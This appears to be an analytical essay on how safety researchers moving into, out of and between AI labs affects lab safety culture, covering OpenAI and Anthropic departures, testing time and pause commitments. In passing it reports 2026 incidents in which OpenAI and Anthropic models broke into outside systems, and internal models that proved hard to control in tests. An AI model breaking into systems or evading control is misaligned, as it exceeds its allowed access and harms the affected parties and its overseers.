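In a 2012 study of the "revolving door" between government and business, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Their clients had evidently been paying for access as well as expertise. If OpenAI mainly wanted access to the Pentagon's leaders, a man who had fallen out with Hegseth would be an odd choice, although he may still have friends in the army.

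Former officials can also make a company more careful. In 2017, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster reported that measures of risk at American financial firms fell after they hired people from their regulators. The firms may already have decided to take fewer risks, but the result is consistent with regulators bringing caution with them. Those recruits had spent their careers looking for dangerous behaviour at banks, so the closest equivalent at an AI lab would be someone who had tested models for a government, rather than a general or an army secretary.

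### From the labs to government

People also move from technology companies into military roles. In June 2025, the US Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels to help the army adopt new technology quickly. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, Bob McGrew, its former research chief, Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. They could warn officers about how AI models fail, but none was known mainly for safety work, and the army did not present that as their task.

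Lab researchers who joined state AI institutes are a better example of people carrying caution from one employer to another. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took senior posts at Britain's institute. In April 2024, Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute. These recruits brought knowledge of the models and the labs to governments that had little experience of testing advanced models. Both institutes later tested new models for dangerous abilities.

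Ministers and officials had created the institutes to run tests, so the recruits did not cause governments to start testing. They probably influenced which tests the institutes chose and how well the institutes ran them, but they could not control the institutes' priorities. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

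Officials who test models may also hope to work for a lab later. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A government tester might similarly hesitate to write a damaging report about a lab they hope to join. Rules that make testers wait before joining a lab would reduce this risk, but would also keep people experienced in finding dangerous behaviour away from the companies that need them.

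### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could adapt Singh and Agrawal's method to safety practices. They would first list practices that no law requires and no lab has published, such as giving testers a model at least four weeks before launch or letting a safety team postpone a release without an executive's approval. They would then compare teams that hired someone from a lab that used a given practice with teams that hired a similar person, at about the same time, from a lab that did not.

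For illustration, imagine that 30% of the teams in both groups used the practice at the start. Two years later, 60% of the first group and 45% of the second group use it. The estimated effect of the hires is:

(60 − 30) − (45 − 30) = 15 percentage points

The other 15 points of the first group's increase would have other causes, such as advice from a shared evaluator.

Non-compete agreements in London could help show whether recruits bring safety practices with them or are hired because managers already plan to adopt those practices. A researcher who accepts a job may have to wait six or twelve months before starting it. If her new team adopts a practice from her previous employer during the wait, managers had probably already decided to change and hired her as part of the plan. If the team adopts it only after she arrives, and teams whose recruits arrive later also adopt it later, she is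 much more likely to be the reason. A study would need to compare people of similar seniority, because senior staff tend to wait longer.

Researchers would also have to follow each team for a year after the newcomer left, to see whether the practice continued. Recording how much authority she had and whether she arrived with former colleagues would show whether safety practices resemble the work of the surgeons and analysts.

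The biggest difficulty is finding enough teams to study. With 20 teams in each group, a gap between 60% and 45% could easily be due to chance. A simple comparison would need about 170 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, and the whole industry may not have that many suitable hires. Following several practices in each team would help somewhat, as would launch schedules, meeting notes and interviews, which could show who first proposed a practice and who resisted it. The labs would have to give independent researchers access to these records, including records of launches that went ahead over a newcomer's objections.

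## Is a lab less safe after its safety staff leave?

When a safety researcher leaves, the lab may lose the only person who remembers why a test exists. OpenAI is the best lab to study for such losses because many of its safety staff left in 2024. Since then, some outward signs of its safety culture have worsened and others have improved. Testing time has declined most clearly, but it began to fall before the best-known resignations.

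### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led it. Both announced in May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

Leike left in protest. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. In Leike's view, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive six months earlier, made no such complaint when he left and said he was confident that OpenAI would build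 safe AI. He soon founded a rival lab, Safe Superintelligence.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then defended the company's record and promised rigorous testing, but conceded that nobody had a proven method for making such systems safe.

John Schulman, who had taken over the alignment research, left in August. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for more advanced AI, left in October because he wanted to publish freely and thought he would have more influence outside. Lilian Weng, the head of safety systems, left in November. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, resigned soon afterwards and wrote of "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture", according to Futurism. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, estimated that about half of the 30 or so people working on the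 risks of highly advanced AI had gone by August.

### What changed at OpenAI

OpenAI reduced the number of specialised safety teams but gave its board's safety committee more formal power. In September 2024 the company made the committee responsible for overseeing safety and allowed it to delay launches. Outsiders do not know how often the committee has tried to delay a launch.

Safety leadership has been less stable. Johannes Heidecke replaced Weng as head of safety systems and left in 2026, when OpenAI put Mia Glaese in charge of both research and safety. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told WIRED that safety work would now have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Earlier involvement could help because faults are easier to fix early. But a safety team that reports to the person responsible for building the model may find it harder to recommend stopping.

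OpenAI's testing time fell between 2023 and 2025. The company spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In May 2024 it released GPT-4o, a day before Sutskever announced his departure. An anonymous employee later told The Washington Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the employee said, as quoted in TechYes' *Openai safety concerns agi*. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine a new model. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient.

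The rushed testing of GPT-4o may have contributed to Leike's resignation, but it cannot have resulted from it because it happened first. If hurried testing drives out people who care about testing, and their absence makes it easier to hurry the next round, then departures are partly a symptom of a weaker safety culture and partly a cause of further weakening.

OpenAI also published less about some models. It released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, arguing that the model was not at the frontier. But Google, which had not lost its safety leaders, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a safety report on it, so competition could explain both cases.

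There is some evidence that the remaining staff found it harder to speak. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. This fits Hirschman's prediction that departures weaken the voice of those who stay, but it is the account of one critic who had already left.

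Independent ratings moved in OpenAI's favour. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has asked outside experts to grade the labs since December 2024:

| Lab | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

The first grades came out after the main wave of departures, so OpenAI has no earlier score for comparison. The institute also changed its questions between editions, and the graders relied largely on what companies published or told them. A lab could raise its grade by publishing a whistleblowing policy even if its staff had become more reluctant to use it.

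In 2026 OpenAI had a much worse problem when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The loss of safety staff may not explain this, since Anthropic, which had hired several of them, also disclosed break-ins by its models. Joe Benton, who worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck.

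### Turnover in hospitals and aviation

Hospitals and airlines have much better records than AI labs do of who left and what went wrong. Every August, English hospitals take on a new group of junior doctors. In a 2009 study of almost 300,000 emergency admissions between 2000 and 2008, Min Hua Jen and colleagues compared patients admitted on the changeover day with those admitted a week earlier. After adjustment for differences such as age, the patients admitted on the changeover day had about 6% higher odds of dying, a result only just distinguishable from chance.

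Bad management can both drive staff out and harm patients, which makes turnover look more damaging than it is. Yaa Akosa Antwi and John Bowblis tried to isolate the effect of turnover at California nursing homes. They used changes in local unemployment, because nurses are less likely to quit when other jobs are scarce. In their 2018 paper, a rise of ten percentage points in nurse turnover led to 2.2 more violations at a home's yearly inspection, an increase of 19%. A simpler comparison had suggested an increase of only 1%.

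In a more extreme case, from aviation, President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers in August 1981, well over half of the workforce. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, examined the system that autumn and concluded that it was still operating safely, although it worried about fatigue among the remaining controllers. The aviation authority had made airlines cut their flights, so there were fewer aircraft to handle.

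Unfamiliar teams can be dangerous even when everyone in them is qualified. The same board reported in 1994 that, of the about 15 airline accidents it reviewed for which it had this information, 73% happened on the crew's first day together and 44% on their first flight. That is a small sample, and crews change so often that many safe flights also take place on a first day.

There appears to be no comparable estimate for nuclear plants. None of these percentages applies directly to an AI lab, because a hospital can count outcomes for thousands of patients while a lab may have one serious accident in several years. The studies make it likely that losing experienced staff does some harm. The controllers' case suggests that an organisation can limit the harm by doing less until it has trained replacements, but OpenAI kept releasing models in 2024.

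### Anthropic's weaker promise

A safety commitment can also weaken even when the people who made it have not left. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the firm promise to pause that it had made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors pressed ahead. The company also argued that dangerous abilities were hard to measure, that governments had been slow to act and that one company could not meet the strictest safeguards by itself. In return, it promised regular public reports on its models' risks, with some outside review.

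This reasoning is coherent, but it applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic also had competitors. The original promise was valuable because it would hold even when it was hard to keep.

Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, had resigned about two weeks before. He wrote of repeatedly seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*. His letter was about several world crises as well as AI, and a single resignation doesn't show that safety staff were leaving in large numbers. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. One lab had been losing safety staff while the other had been gaining them, so pressure from rivals explains the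 changes better than departures do.

Anthropic announced its new policy on the day Amodei met Hegseth about military use of Claude, but no public evidence shows that the Pentagon influenced the policy. That week the company loosened its limit on building more powerful models and kept its two limits on how customers could use its models.

### The departures of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his statement that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Axios reported that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which makes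 a financial motive unlikely.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A senior employee's willingness to say this under his own name is a good sign that staff can speak openly, but what he said is less reassuring about whether the company can act on their concerns. Amodei called for the industry to slow down that month.

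Coxon worked on making models more capable, so his departure did not shrink Anthropic's safety staff. OpenAI lost a member of its safety staff in David Robinson, whose departure was announced in early October. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026).

Robinson objected to OpenAI's method of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", which become larger as models become more capable. He wanted labs to plan slowly and build in layers of protection, like nuclear plants or busy airports, so that one human error could not cause a disaster. In three and a half years, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee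 Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

OpenAI answered that it does not let models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had some evidence for this, having shelved a model called Astra that same week after it failed its safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). But cancelling a release only prevents accidents that would have happened after release. The Hugging Face break-in started in a test environment, so a decision not to release the model would have come too late to prevent it.

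Neither resignation could have caused the labs' earlier slowdowns. OpenAI was slowing its frontier work by 19 August, as Albergotti (2026) noted in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, and Fortune reported on 2 September that Anthropic had paused some training. Both companies were responding to what their own models had done.

Robinson concluded that much of the pressure for safety has to come "from outside the company". American nuclear regulators applied such pressure in 1996, when they kept three reactors at the Millstone plant in Connecticut shut after workers had reported safety problems and said they suffered for it. Before the reactors could restart, the regulators required independent monitors to check how the owner handled employees' concerns. Two eventually reopened. No AI regulator can currently close a lab on the grounds that its staff are afraid to speak.

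None of these people gave government work as a reason for leaving. OpenAI won its first large Pentagon contract in 2025, a year after Leike and Sutskever left, and Coxon, Benton and Robinson objected to the race for more capable models. Others, such as Alex Turner at Google DeepMind, resigned over military contracts. Someone could object to both, but cancelling every defence contract would not have addressed any of Robinson's complaints.

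### Should safety staff leave?

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, thinks safety staff should leave frontier AI companies. In October, in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he argued that safety work at the labs is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He does not expect adequate regulation in time. He also rejects the argument that a particular company or country has to win the race because its rivals would be worse.

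Bengio admits that he ignored similar warnings for years because he loved his work, and he thinks some of the people he is addressing are doing the same. He also has jobs to offer them at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He therefore has a stake in whether researchers leave their labs, but those who do could keep working on safety at LawZero.

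He concedes that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. This is the main argument for staying, because someone inside may see a fault months before an evaluator does and can object before the lab has committed to a launch. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their places, and continuing, which may mean taking part in enormous harm.

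Whether a researcher does more good by staying depends on who would replace her and how often the lab acts on what she reports:

faults fixed because she stays = (faults she finds − faults her replacement would find) × share the lab fixes

Suppose a safety researcher would find ten serious faults a year if she stayed at a lab, and her replacement would find seven. If the lab fixes 80% of reported faults, her staying leads to 2.4 more fixes a year. If it fixes 10%, her staying leads to only 0.3 more. At an outside evaluator, she would find three faults a year that the lab had missed and get half of them fixed, which is 1.5 fixes. Staying is then better only if the lab fixes more than half of the faults its staff report, or more than 15% if it would leave her post empty.

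Leike had a strong case for leaving on this test, even though OpenAI would have struggled to replace him, as it showed by dissolving his team. OpenAI had not given the team the computing power it needed, and he was able to continue similar research at Anthropic. Robinson's case is less clear. OpenAI evidently acts on some test results, but he wrote that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider bigger changes, let alone make them. Benton probably gave up less by leaving, because Anthropic attracts plenty of applicants and he was moving to METR, the outside evaluator.

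The calculation leaves out Bengio's main objection, that good safety work may speed up the race. If a researcher's fix lets a lab release a powerful model two months earlier, she has made that model safer but shortened the time available to prepare for the next one.

It also changes if many people follow his advice. A lab can replace five safety researchers out of 100, but probably not 80. If it lost 80, it would have to slow down, as the aviation authority did in 1981, or release models with less testing. The authority could order every airline to fly less, but a lab can't make its rivals slow down too, so a mass departure from the most cautious lab could easily make things worse.

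### Objecting together

Employees can also stay and press for change as a group. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's main appeal was for lab researchers to stop putting their heads down and "call for different conditions".

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and smaller labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories worried that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress unpredictably. They wanted governments to be able to slow development if necessary, which is a weaker request than an immediate pause.

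The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). That is more than any of the 2026 letters against Pentagon contracts received, but only about a third of the total for the 2018 Maven petition. It was also much safer to sign, because Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it and both companies endorsed it. Staff were asking the government for something their managers also wanted, so the letter is weak evidence of whether staff could have overruled those managers.

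A joint request suits the problem better than a resignation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that it was too risky for any lab to slow down alone. Benton adds that companies could face antitrust claims if they agreed among themselves to hold back. Only a government can remove that risk and apply the same limit to everyone.

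AI executives made several public statements after the letter, but none of them obliges a lab to slow down. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the need to slow AI development. In September he backed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and both men spoke to the United Nations Security Council about the recent incidents. AI executives signed a non-binding White House accord at about the same time. The letter may have made these statements easier, though the summer's break-ins gave the companies a stronger reason to make them.

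Axios reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep such models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

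Employees matter more as a safeguard if a lab keeps a model for internal use only. Customers and independent researchers can find faults in a released model, but almost nobody outside the lab can examine an internal one. If the staff who doubt that model resign, the lab loses some of the few people who could notice it misbehaving.
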